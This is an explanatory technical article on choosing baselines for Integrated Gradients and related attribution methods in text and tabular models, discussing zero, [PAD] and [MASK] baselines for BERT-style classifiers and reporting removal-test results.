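# Baselines for attribution methods on text and tabular data

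## How Integrated Gradients works and why it needs a baseline

Integrated Gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a number, called an attribution, that measures how much that feature raised or lowered the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image, text and chemistry models.

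Integrated Gradients (IG) requires the user to supply a baseline, a second input that stands for absent information. The attributions divide up the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. For a photograph, the usual baseline is a black image of the same size. A sentence or a row of customer records has no obvious baseline, and different baselines can give different attributions for the same prediction.

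Attribution is defined relative to a baseline. For a model F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline x′, an attribution of the prediction F(x) relative to x′ is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by pointing to how people assign blame, arguing that when people call something a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

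### Where the plain gradient fails

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature measures how fast the output changes when that feature alone changes a little. It seems like a reasonable score because people who debug linear models already multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, and the gradient is the closest thing a deep network has to a coefficient.

The gradient fails as an attribution score on a simple function with one input. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The function rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Moving x from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 therefore raises the output from 0 to 1, and only x can account for that change. But the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input both give x a score of 0.

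This is called saturation, and it is common in trained networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the online journal Distill, plots an image classifier's output at blends between a baseline and a photograph. As the blend moves toward the photograph, the score for the correct class climbs early and then hardly changes. Smooth functions can saturate too. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1 with baseline 0, where the output has risen by 0.993 but the slope at the input is 0.034.

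### The formula and its approximation

IG collects slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input. The points x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1, form a straight interpolation path: at α = 0 the model receives the baseline, at α = 1 the input, and at α = 0.5 an even blend of the two. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The attribution for feature i is the average slope for that feature along the path, multiplied by the feature's change from baseline to input. In the one-input example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. The input changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the full change in the model's output.

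A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ [∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ], for k = 1, …, m

With m = 1, the only point in the sum is the input itself, so the result in the example is 2 × 0 = 0, the same wrong answer as using the gradient alone. Five steps give 0.8 and twenty-five give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the true integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because its output is highly nonlinear.

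### Completeness and the other axioms

The attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the feature attributions add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. To see why, consider moving from the baseline to the input in tiny steps. Each step changes the features slightly, and the output changes by very nearly the sum, over all features, of the slope for that feature times its change. As the steps shrink, the sum of each feature's products along the path approaches its attribution, and the total over all features approaches the full change in output. Formally, this follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus. The argument needs a function that is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, and networks built from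 ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers qualify.

Completeness matters most when someone uses the model's score as a quantity, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data. If the output at the baseline is near zero, the attributions add up to roughly the output for the input being explained, and the reader can almost ignore the baseline. Completeness also helps users check the calculation. If the attributions do not add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, the user should increase the number of steps.

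However, the equation doesn't help in choosing a baseline, because it holds for every baseline and for curved paths as well as straight ones. It determines the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG around a list of such properties, which they call axioms. Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and baseline differ only in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution (the plain gradient fails this in the example above). A feature on which the function does not depend must get zero. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for two networks that give the same output on every input, even if their architectures differ. Linearity requires that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions.

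Methods that integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input are the only ones that always satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second part of sensitivity. Of these paths, only the straight line guarantees equal scores for two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey point out that each proof of this kind fixes the class of methods in advance, and none of the axioms determines which baseline to use.

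### The minimum of two numbers

IG is unique only among methods that use a single path. The best-known alternative that averages over several paths is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. This method starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from switching that feature, taken over all possible orders.

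IG and the Shapley value give different attributions for min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), where the output rises from 0 to 1. IG follows the straight path of points (α, 3α). After the start, x₁ is always the smaller number on this path, so the slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the attributions are (1, 0). The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be switched from baseline to input. In either order, the minimum stays at 0 until the second feature is switched, so the whole change is attributed to that feature, and the average is (½, ½).

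Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call it misleading to assign the whole minimum to one input, since this hides the fact that both inputs matter. The rule they designed for their own method gives each input half. IG's answer is still correct for the path it uses, where x₂ is always three times x₁ and a small change in x₂ never alters the minimum. The Shapley value is more useful to someone who wants to know whether x₂ was needed at all.

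Computing the Shapley value exactly is impractical when there are many features, because n features have n! orders. Even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so in practice people sample a few orders. Each order also requires running the model on mixtures of features from the input and the baseline, which may be out-of-distribution, that is, unlike anything in the training data. IG has a seemingly milder version of this problem, since its blended points may not resemble training data either.

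### DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and Expected Gradients

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the input and a reference input through the network, measures how much each neuron's activation differs between the two, and propagates those differences back to the features in a single backward pass. The user chooses the reference based on which differences are worth measuring, and can also use several references and average the results. For example, the reference can be all zeros for handwritten digits on a black background, or the background frequencies of the four letters for DNA. DeepLIFT's scores add up to the difference in outputs, as IG's do, but Sundararajan and colleagues show two networks that compute the same function and get different DeepLIFT scores.

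Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging IG over many baselines drawn from the data, so its reference is a distribution of inputs rather than a single input.

Expected Gradients uses the training data as its reference. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

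where E is an average over baselines x′ drawn at random from the training data and positions α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey write the same formula for Gradient SHAP, so the difference between the two is mostly one of name and software.

With averaging, completeness now means that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. Suppose the one-input example has two equally likely baselines, 0 and 0.5. IG gives x an attribution of 1 from the first and 0.5 from the second. The average is 0.75, which equals the output of 1 minus the average baseline output of 0.25.

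### What a baseline has to do

Another example from Sarpong and Commey shows how much IG's attributions depend on the baseline. Let F = x₁ × x₂ and let the input be (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), IG gives (½, ½). From the baseline (1, 0), it gives (0, 1), because x₁ doesn't change and x₂ accounts for the entire increase in F. Both results are correct and satisfy completeness, but they explain the same prediction relative to different baselines.

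Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that gives an output near zero and carries no signal of its own. A near-zero output is not enough because an attacker can alter a picture of a microscope so slightly that no one notices and still bring the classifier's score for "elephant" to zero. With that picture as the baseline, the attributions for a photograph of an elephant would partly reflect the attacker's alterations. A black image works well because it is a valid input for the model, a person would agree that it shows nothing, and the output for most classes is close to zero.

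Even the black image has a known flaw, which comes from the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). When a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, this factor is zero, so the attribution is zero too. Black pixels therefore get no attribution, even when they make up the body of a killer whale. The *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* article gives a medical example in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's recorded level is 0. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0, although such a level would be fatal.

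### How text and table rows reach a model

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The language model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, often of several hundred numbers, learned in training. Tokens also have identification numbers, but these are arbitrary labels, so a slope along them would be meaningless. IG therefore works on the embeddings. The path runs from the baseline vectors to the actual ones, and each coordinate gets its own attribution. The user adds up the attributions within each embedding to get one score per token. These scores still sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the baseline.

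No token is an obvious equivalent of a black image. The vocabulary is a finite list of vectors, nearly all of which represent some piece of text, and a point between two of them usually corresponds to no token. Deleting a word does not help either, because the formula subtracts the baseline from the input position by position, so the deleted word's position still needs a vector. Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros and acknowledged that it is not a valid text input.

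In tabular data, numeric columns such as age or income enter the model as numbers, often after rescaling, while categorical columns need to be encoded first. One-hot encoding turns a housing column with the values "own", "rent" and "other" into (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1); some models learn an embedding for each category instead. An income of zero is a valid entry that carries information, because it describes a person who earns nothing. If the analyst has rescaled the column to have a mean of zero, zero describes a person with an average income instead. For the housing column, (0, 0, 0) represents none of the categories, but no row in the training data contains it.

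For images, a single baseline comes close to meeting every requirement. For text and tabular data, the requirements conflict because candidates that appear to contain no information tend to be invalid inputs, while valid candidates tend to contain some.

### Measuring attributions by removal

The true attributions of a real network are unknown, so most experimenters test faithfulness (how well the attributions reflect what the model uses) by removing the highest-scoring features and measuring how much the prediction changes. Three measures of faithfulness are common.

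This measure is the change in log-odds after removal, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the probability of the predicted class drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.41, a change of −1.79. A larger fall is better. Shrikumar and colleagues used a version that compares two classes. They erased up to 20% of the pixels of a handwritten digit and measured how far the log-odds shifted from the original digit towards another. Some papers on text models use "log-odds" for a simpler quantity, the change in the logarithm of the probability, which in the same example is ln(0.6 / 0.9) = −0.41, so figures under the two definitions are not comparable.

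*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency, along with a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's probability for the class it predicted from the full text when the top-scored words are removed. A drop from 0.90 to 0.40 gives 0.50, and high is good because the model evidently relied on those words. Sufficiency is the drop when *only* the top-scored words remain. If the probability is still 0.85, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and low is good.

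DeYoung and colleagues offered these as simple first measures and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. Removing features may leave a text or image out-of-distribution, and the score may fall for that reason alone. The experimenter also has to replace the removed features with something, so a removal test has a baseline of its own and can favour attributions that used the same one. In the Distill article's tests on 1,000 images, IG with a blurred image as its baseline did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

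## The zero embedding in the first text models

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to two text networks, using vectors of zeros as the baseline. They judged the attributions by reading them and ran no removal test on text. Transformer models have since replaced both kinds of network, but the Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP* still lists the zero baseline among the options for text, with a warning that the choice of baseline substantially affects the results.

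### Question classification and translation

The first network sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for. Engineers often write rules for this by hand, such as one saying that a question starting with "when" calls for a date. Sundararajan and colleagues instead trained a classifier on questions from WikiTableQuestions and used IG to see which words it relied on, hoping to find new rules from the network. The dataset has 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables, according to *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up that shares two authors with the IG paper.

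The attributions largely matched rules already in use, such as "how many" indicating a numeric answer. They also suggested a new rule, that "total number" indicates one too, and exposed a fault in the classifier. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the word "charles" pushed it towards a yes/no answer, presumably because the name appeared in yes/no questions in the training data.

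The published evidence is nine questions with their words coloured by score. A reader can see that the coloured words make sense, but cannot tell from the colours whether the classifier depends on them. Sundararajan and colleagues could have checked this directly by replacing "charles" with another first name and seeing whether the yes/no probability changed, but they report no such test. They distrusted tests of this kind in general, partly because of the out-of-distribution problem described earlier.

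The second network was Google's 2016 translation system, built from LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one token at a time and keep a memory of earlier ones. Every token of the translation has its own probability, so Sundararajan and colleagues attributed each one separately to the tokens of the source sentence. For "good morning ladies and gentlemen", translated as "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren", most of the attribution for "und" went to "and", and most for "Morgen" to "morning". This network needed the 100 to 1,000 steps mentioned earlier.

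The baseline for the translation model sets every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. Because the markers are the same in the input and the baseline, they score exactly 0 however much the network uses them, as black pixels do with a black baseline. The baseline also keeps the sentence's length, so the scores divide up the effect of which tokens fill the positions and leave out any effect of sentence length.

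### From embeddings to one score per token

Let eᵢ be the embedding of token i and bᵢ its baseline vector. The user moves all the tokens together along the path, so that at step k of m token i has the vector bᵢ + (k/m)(eᵢ − bᵢ). With a zero baseline this is just (k/m)eᵢ, the original sentence with every embedding scaled down by the same factor. If gᵢ is the gradient for token i averaged over these steps, its score is

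sᵢ = gᵢ · (eᵢ − bᵢ)

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) writes the score for a token as a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. This gives the sum within each embedding described earlier.

Seldon's *Integrated gradients for text classification on the IMDB dataset*, a software tutorial, explains a classifier that reads film reviews cut to 100 words and represents each word with 50 numbers. It runs IG with 50 steps and gets 5,000 attributions per review, one for each number, which the user sums into 100 word scores. The default baseline is described as "a sequence of zeros", which can mislead readers because the zeros are token numbers, not embedding values. Token number 0 in this dataset is padding, so the model looks up the padding token's embedding, which need not be a vector of zeros.

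*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), an earlier preprint, applies integrated gradients (IG) to an LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Given "the shareholders claimed more", the model assigned "than" a probability of 0.5307 as the next word. IG, with all embeddings scaled up from zero, gave scores of −0.1814 for "the", −0.1363 for "shareholders", 0.1890 for "claimed" and 0.6609 for "more". The plain gradient gave "more" −0.0009, an implausible score for a word that so often comes before "than". The four IG scores sum to 0.5322, but exact scores would sum to 0.5307 minus the probability at the baseline. That probability can't be negative, so the excess must come from approximating the integral with a sum.

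### Three words and two baselines

A linear model shows the role of the baseline clearly. Suppose a sentiment model multiplies each word's embedding by the weights w = (1, −1) and adds up the results, with a higher output meaning a more favourable text. The text is "good the dull", with the embeddings below. The gradient is w everywhere, so a word with embedding e and baseline b scores w · (e − b). The table compares the zero baseline with a baseline of (0, 1) at every position. The last column keeps the zero baseline but replaces the sum over coordinates with the norm (length) of the word's attribution vector.

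| Word | Embedding | Sum, baseline (0, 0) | Sum, baseline (0, 1) | Norm, baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (2, 0) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| the | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| dull | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 1 | 4 | 3.71 |

The model's output is 1 for the text, 0 at the zero baseline and −3 at the other baseline, so the two sets of sums correctly add up to 1 and 4. With the zero baseline, "the" contributes nothing and "dull" lowers the output. The other baseline, (0, 1), happens to be the embedding of "dull", so the text is compared with "dull dull dull". In that comparison, "the" raises the output and "dull" contributes nothing.

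In a linear model, changing the baseline subtracts the same number, w · b, from every word's score, so the order of the signed scores stays the same. But the order by absolute size changes, since "dull" comes second with the zero baseline and last with the other. The two most influential words regardless of sign are therefore different.

In a nonlinear model, changing the baseline can also change the signed order of the scores. The average gradient for one word depends on the values that the other words take along the path, so a new baseline can raise one score and lower another. Suppose a model multiplies the values of the two words in "good dull", 2 and −1, instead of adding them. LSTMs contain such multiplications in the gates that control their memory. The output is −2, and the zero baseline gives each word a score of −1. The baseline (0, 1) gives "good" 0 and "dull" −2, while (0, −1)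 gives "good" −2 and "dull" 0. All three pairs of scores satisfy completeness, but the last two rank the words in opposite orders.

The norm column shows what a user loses by measuring the length of each token's vector instead of summing its coordinates. "Dull" gets a positive score although it lowers the output. "The" gets 0.71 although its two coordinates cancel and it has no effect. The total, 3.71, corresponds to no quantity in the model. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) used a zero baseline with norms on the transformer model BERT to compare the highest-scoring words with the words that crowd workers had marked as evidence for the correct answer. Positive scores are convenient for selecting the highest-scoring words, but the selection can then include words that count against the answer.

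The norm also has a less obvious defect, which is that it depends on the choice of axes in the embedding space. Rotating all the embeddings and the weights by 45 degrees doesn't change the model's output for any text, and the summed scores are still 2, 0 and −1, but the norm for "the" falls from 0.71 to 0. This makes the norm hard to defend as an account of what the word did. The signed sum is the better default, and using a norm instead needs justification.

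### A near-zero score and no signal

For the Penn Treebank model, the zero embedding mostly met the first requirement described earlier, a near-zero score. Sundararajan and colleagues plotted the probability of the next word in 20 passages as they scaled the embeddings of the first ten words from zero to full size. All but one of the curves started near zero. In the exception, the next word was outside the model's vocabulary, and the model gave the symbol for unknown words a noticeable probability even with no context.

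A language model spreads its probability over thousands of words, so most words get a probability near zero at any baseline. A classifier with a few classes has to give at least one of them a substantial probability. The published examples from the question classifier show four answer types, and if four probabilities sum to 1, at least one is 0.25 or more. The zero vector may therefore meet the requirement of a near-zero prediction for one class but not for another. A neutral prediction is a more sensible target for such models, and the 2017 paper describes the natural baseline as one where the prediction is neutral. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) later applied the near-zero check to padding and mask tokens.

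Mudrakarta and colleagues had a similar problem with a network that answers questions about pictures. Their baseline kept the picture but left the question empty. They excluded every case where the input and the baseline got the same top answer, because they considered attributions uninformative in those cases. Such cases can't have been rare, since the network kept about 44% of its original accuracy with no question at all.

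The second requirement is that the baseline carries no signal of its own. The doctored microscope picture described earlier has a simple counterpart in text. In the linear model above, let the baseline be (3, 0) at the position of "good", (0, 0) at "the" and (0, 3) at "dull". These contribute 3, 0 and −3, so the output at the baseline is 0, as required. The scores are now −1 for "good", 0 for "the" and 2 for "dull". They add up to 1 as they should, but they are absurd as an explanation because they mostly describe the baseline.

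A vector of zeros may still carry a signal for a particular network. A network adds learned constants, called biases, to its internal sums, and these affect the output even when every input is zero. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) describes an architecture without biases, in which a text made entirely of zero vectors gives every possible next token the same probability. This is about as close to "no signal" as possible, although in the study's large models the zero vector also encodes an actual token, number 0. By contrast, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a zero embedding is out-of-distribution for ordinary models that generate text from left to right, and that these models never learned to treat it as missing input.

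### Whether training shrinks unimportant words

The zero vector is not a valid input, but Sundararajan and colleagues defend its use as a baseline. They argue that training tends to give the vectors of unimportant words small norms, so in the limit an unimportant word would have a vector of zeros. They cite no experiment for this.

It isn't obvious why training should have this effect. Each time a word occurs, training moves its embedding in whichever direction reduces the model's error. If the word makes no difference to the error, its embedding stays at its random starting value. Even a long vector can have no effect on the output. In the linear model, a word at (5, 5) contributes nothing because the weights cancel its coordinates, so shortening the vector would not reduce the error. The shrinking must come from something else, either conflicting updates that average out or an explicit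 penalty on large weights.

Averaging seems to happen in word2vec, a 2013 method that learns a word's vector from the words around it. Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, trained it on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 physics papers. "June", which occurred 73 times and almost always in the same kind of phrase, had a vector of length 5.95. "The" occurred 257,866 times in all sorts of contexts and had a vector of length 1.49. "May", which is both a month and an auxiliary verb, occurred 2,229 times, far more often than any other month, and had the shortest vector of the twelve, at 2.23. Schakel and Wilson's explanation is that different contexts pull such a word's vector in different directions, and the pulls partly cancel.

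This support for zero is limited, because the mean of all the word vectors in that collection had a length of 1.37. "The" was therefore about as long as the mean vector and not close to zero. By comparison, "theory", the most frequent content word, had a length of only 1.90. Schakel and Wilson suspected that the narrow subject matter made the word vectors similar to one another, and the word vectors from Wikipedia text showed no such general similarity. Rare words also had short vectors. Length rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell, so a short vector may belong to a word that rarely appeared in the training text. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) used artificial words to separate the effects of frequency and context, and found that more frequent words had longer vectors when the mix of contexts stayed the same.

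Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, worked out where the point of no information lies. They measure a word's information by KL(w), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the more the words found near w differ from words in general. In their data it was 0.04 for "the" and above 11 for the most specialised words. For the version of word2vec they studied,

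2 KL(w) ≈ (u_w − u₀)ᵀ G (u_w − u₀)

where u_w is the vector of word w, G is a matrix that describes how the model's context vectors vary, and u₀ is the vector that predicts neighbours at their ordinary frequencies. A word carries no information when its vector equals u₀. That point is close to the average of all word vectors weighted by frequency, and close to words such as "the" and "a". When they estimated u₀ from the vectors of "the", "of" and "and", the measured relation had a slope of 0.909, against a theoretical value of 1.

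By the same equations, the zero vector predicts neighbours in proportion to their frequency raised to the power ¾, the distribution from which this version of word2vec draws its random counterexamples in training. A word 10,000 times as common as another then counts as only 1,000 times as common. The zero vector therefore represents a lack of information with slight distortion, which may explain why the squared length measured from zero still followed KL(w) well, with an R² of 0.83. Word2vec does show the tendency that Sundararajan and colleagues describe, but its limit is a different vector from the zero vector they chose.

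Outside word2vec, the pattern is less regular. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites a finding that frequent words have smaller norms in BERT. But *On the Curious Case of ℓ₂ norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022) finds that, for vectors that represent single senses of a word, the squared norm grows with the logarithm of the sense's frequency. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) also reports that the vectors of rare words still depend on their random starting values at the end of training.

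The clearest case of embeddings that shrink almost to zero comes from OLMoE, a language model trained on about 5 trillion tokens. Its training included weight decay, which multiplies every embedding by a number slightly below 1 at each step. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) found 251 tokens with near-zero embeddings, nearly all with norms of about 3 × 10⁻¹². None of the 251 occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, while every token that did occur, including common and uninformative words, had a norm between 0.11 and 0.60. In this model, a near-zero embedding indicates a token that never appeared in training, so the rest of the network had no chance to learn how to process it.

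A word that reveals little about its neighbours is unimportant by word2vec's measure, but it can still matter to the prediction that an attribution method explains. Mudrakarta and colleagues studied Neural Programmer, a network that answers questions from WikiTableQuestions by choosing operations to run on the table. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and deleting it led to a wrong answer. Deleting such stop words from all the questions cut accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%. If a baseline treats the vectors of common function words as nearly equivalent to no input, it will tend to give these words low scores.

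None of this proves that zero is a bad baseline for a given network. The translation and next-word examples look sensible, and a vector of zeros is at least easy to reproduce. But Sundararajan and colleagues gave only a weak mathematical reason for using zero even though it isn't a valid input, and *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) adds that an all-zero vector could lie very close to a word with a specific meaning. Taly and Sundararajan had already changed their own practice in their 2018 study with Mudrakarta, where they used a row of padding embeddings as the empty question.

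## Padding and mask tokens in BERT sentiment classifiers

The vocabulary of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, includes several special tokens that stand for no particular word, which makes them candidates for a text baseline. BERT is an encoder, a transformer that reads a whole text at once and computes a vector for each token from all the tokens around it. Its developers trained it by picking about 15% of the tokens in a text, replacing most of these with [MASK], and having the network predict the originals. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version, and DistilBERT, a smaller one, followed in 2019. To turn such a model into a sentiment classifier, an engineer adds an output layer and continues the training on reviews labelled positive or negative, a step called fine-tuning.

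### Building the baseline sentence

The tokenizer adds a classification token at the start of each text and a separator token at the end, and the classifier computes its prediction from the vector at the classification token. The usual baseline keeps these two tokens and replaces everything between them. For "a fine film", the baseline is the classification token, three [PAD] tokens and the separator token. The Python library ferret, which is used to explain such models, builds its baseline this way. The classification and separator tokens are the same in the input and the baseline, so they always score 0, like the start and end markers in the translation network.

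Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a software tutorial, keeps every special token in place in the baseline, including [UNK], which stands for a word that the vocabulary lacks. The tutorial's film reviews come from a dataset that it limits to the 10,000 most frequent words, and every other word becomes [UNK]. In one negative review, the actor's "performance was quite [UNK]". The missing word is presumably an adjective, and the classifier may well react to the gap, but the score for that position is always 0 because the input and the baseline have the same token there.

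An encoder also receives an attention mask, a list of ones and zeros that determines which positions it attends to. Normally, padding gets a zero and the network ignores it. ferret sets the whole list to ones, and Seldon reuses the list from the original sentence, so in both cases the network attends to the [PAD] tokens that replace words. IG needs this because an ignored position has a gradient of zero at every step of the path. But the baseline then uses [PAD] in a way that did not occur in training.

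BERT adds an embedding of each word's position in the text to its word embedding, then rescales the sum to a standard size. ferret interpolates only the word embeddings, and the model adds the positions afterwards. Seldon interpolates the output of the whole embedding layer, after the addition and rescaling. Neither replaces the position embeddings, because each token has the same position in the input and the baseline. Replacing them would produce scores that mix the effect of a word with the effect of its place in the sentence.

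In the 2017 networks, a zero embedding gave the network no input at that position. In BERT, the position embedding remains when the word embedding is zero, and the rescaling brings it up to the magnitude of a normal input. Interpolating word embeddings from zero therefore starts from an input that encodes positions but no words.

### How training shaped each vector

The candidates differ mainly in what the network learned about them during training.

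| Baseline | What training did to the vector | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing, since it is not in the vocabulary | The network has never read it |
| [PAD] | Changed it only indirectly, since the network ignores padding | The network never learned how to read it |
| [UNK] | Fitted it to text that the vocabulary can't represent | It signals a rare word or symbol |
| [MASK] | Fitted it to blanks in all kinds of sentences | It signals a hidden word that the context may reveal |
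| Average embedding | Fitted the individual vectors, but never their average | It may resemble no token at all |

Researchers disagree about whether training changes the embedding of [PAD]. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Joseph Enguehard calls the token untrained and writes its embedding as a row of zeros, whereas *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* suggests that pre-training or fine-tuning may change it. BERT's design makes some change likely, because the model uses the same embedding table to read tokens and to score candidates for a masked position. [PAD] is never the correct candidate, so training pushes its score down by adjusting its vector, even though the network ignores [PAD] as an input. The resulting vector has been shaped by training, but not to represent a missing word.

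[UNK] stands for a word that is present but unreadable, which makes it a less natural baseline than its name suggests. BERT also rarely encounters it, because the tokenizer splits most unfamiliar words into known pieces. None of the experiments below includes it. The average embedding has some support from word2vec, where the vector that carries no information lies close to the mean of all word vectors. However, that mean gave common words more weight, while a plain average over the vocabulary counts an obscure fragment as much as "the".

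### The case for the mask token

Enguehard argues that an untrained [PAD] vector could by chance lie close to some words and far from others. [MASK] has replaced words of every kind in training, so ideally it is equally close to all words. A path from [MASK] also resembles pre-training, in which the model regularly processed texts with masked words. He recommends [MASK] for any model that has one, but concedes that a trained token seems to conflict with the idea of an uninformative baseline.

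The part about distances is only a hope, since Enguehard reports no measurements of them. Even equal distances would not settle the question, because two words can be equally far from [MASK] in directions that a sentiment classifier weighs very differently.

Replacing a word with [MASK] can leave some of its meaning in place, because BERT is trained to predict masked words from their neighbours. In "a dull, lifeless and [MASK] film", for example, BERT can infer an unfavourable adjective. Plain IG avoids this problem at the baseline itself, where every word is masked and no context remains, but the problem can return further along the path, where each position holds a blend of [MASK] and the real word. Although [MASK] is a familiar token, a text made entirely of masks is also out-of-distribution, because BERT's training masked only a fraction of the words at a time.

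The argument from training is therefore not enough to choose between the two tokens, but we can measure how a classifier responds to each.

### Model output at the two baselines

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* reports a model's output for texts of five lengths made only of [MASK] or only of [PAD]. Ideally, the output is near zero.

| Length in tokens | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
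| Output for all [MASK] | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Output for all [PAD] | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The paper does not name the model or the unit of the outputs. Values above 1 cannot be probabilities, so the outputs are probably logits. If they are differences between the logits of two classes, an output of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of 51% for one class, which is almost neutral. An output of 0.80 corresponds to 69%, and 1.36 to 80%.

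At 25 tokens and above, [MASK] clearly meets the near-zero requirement better than [PAD]. At length 1, the two tokens are equally poor. If a one-word review had an output of 3, IG with [MASK] would attribute only 1.64 to the word, because the baseline's output is already 1.36. The [PAD] outputs also fall and then rise again as length increases, so a user who checks the output at one length can't assume that it holds at another.

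### Plain IG with each token

Enguehard used removal tests to check whether IG finds the right words with each baseline token. He followed the set-up in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021), which used [PAD] as the baseline. The set-up covers BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each fine-tuned on three film-review datasets: SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes, which contain short passages (about 25 words on average in SST2), and IMDB, which contains full reviews. The tests either remove the top-scored 20% of words or keep only those words. IG used 50 steps.

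The table shows Enguehard's results for plain IG, with the [PAD] figure before the arrow and the [MASK] figure after it. Log-odds here means the change in log probability.

| Dataset and model | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Log-odds (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 0.251 → 0.445 | 0.273 → 0.151 | −0.95 → −1.96 |
| SST2, RoBERTa | 0.227 → 0.405 | 0.315 → 0.226 | −0.73 → −1.44 |
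| SST2, BERT | 0.235 → 0.345 | 0.398 → 0.352 | −0.66 → −0.98 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.186 → 0.534 | 0.201 → 0.043 | −0.47 → −1.50 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.169 → 0.441 | 0.114 → 0.033 | −0.50 → −1.35 |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.117 → 0.302 | 0.288 → 0.224 | −0.58 → −1.58 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 → 0.341 | 0.190 → 0.163 | −0.42 → −0.54 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 0.151 → 0.354 | 0.312 → 0.242 | −0.36 → −0.79 |
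| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.201 → 0.307 | 0.414 → 0.410 | −0.80 → −1.19 |

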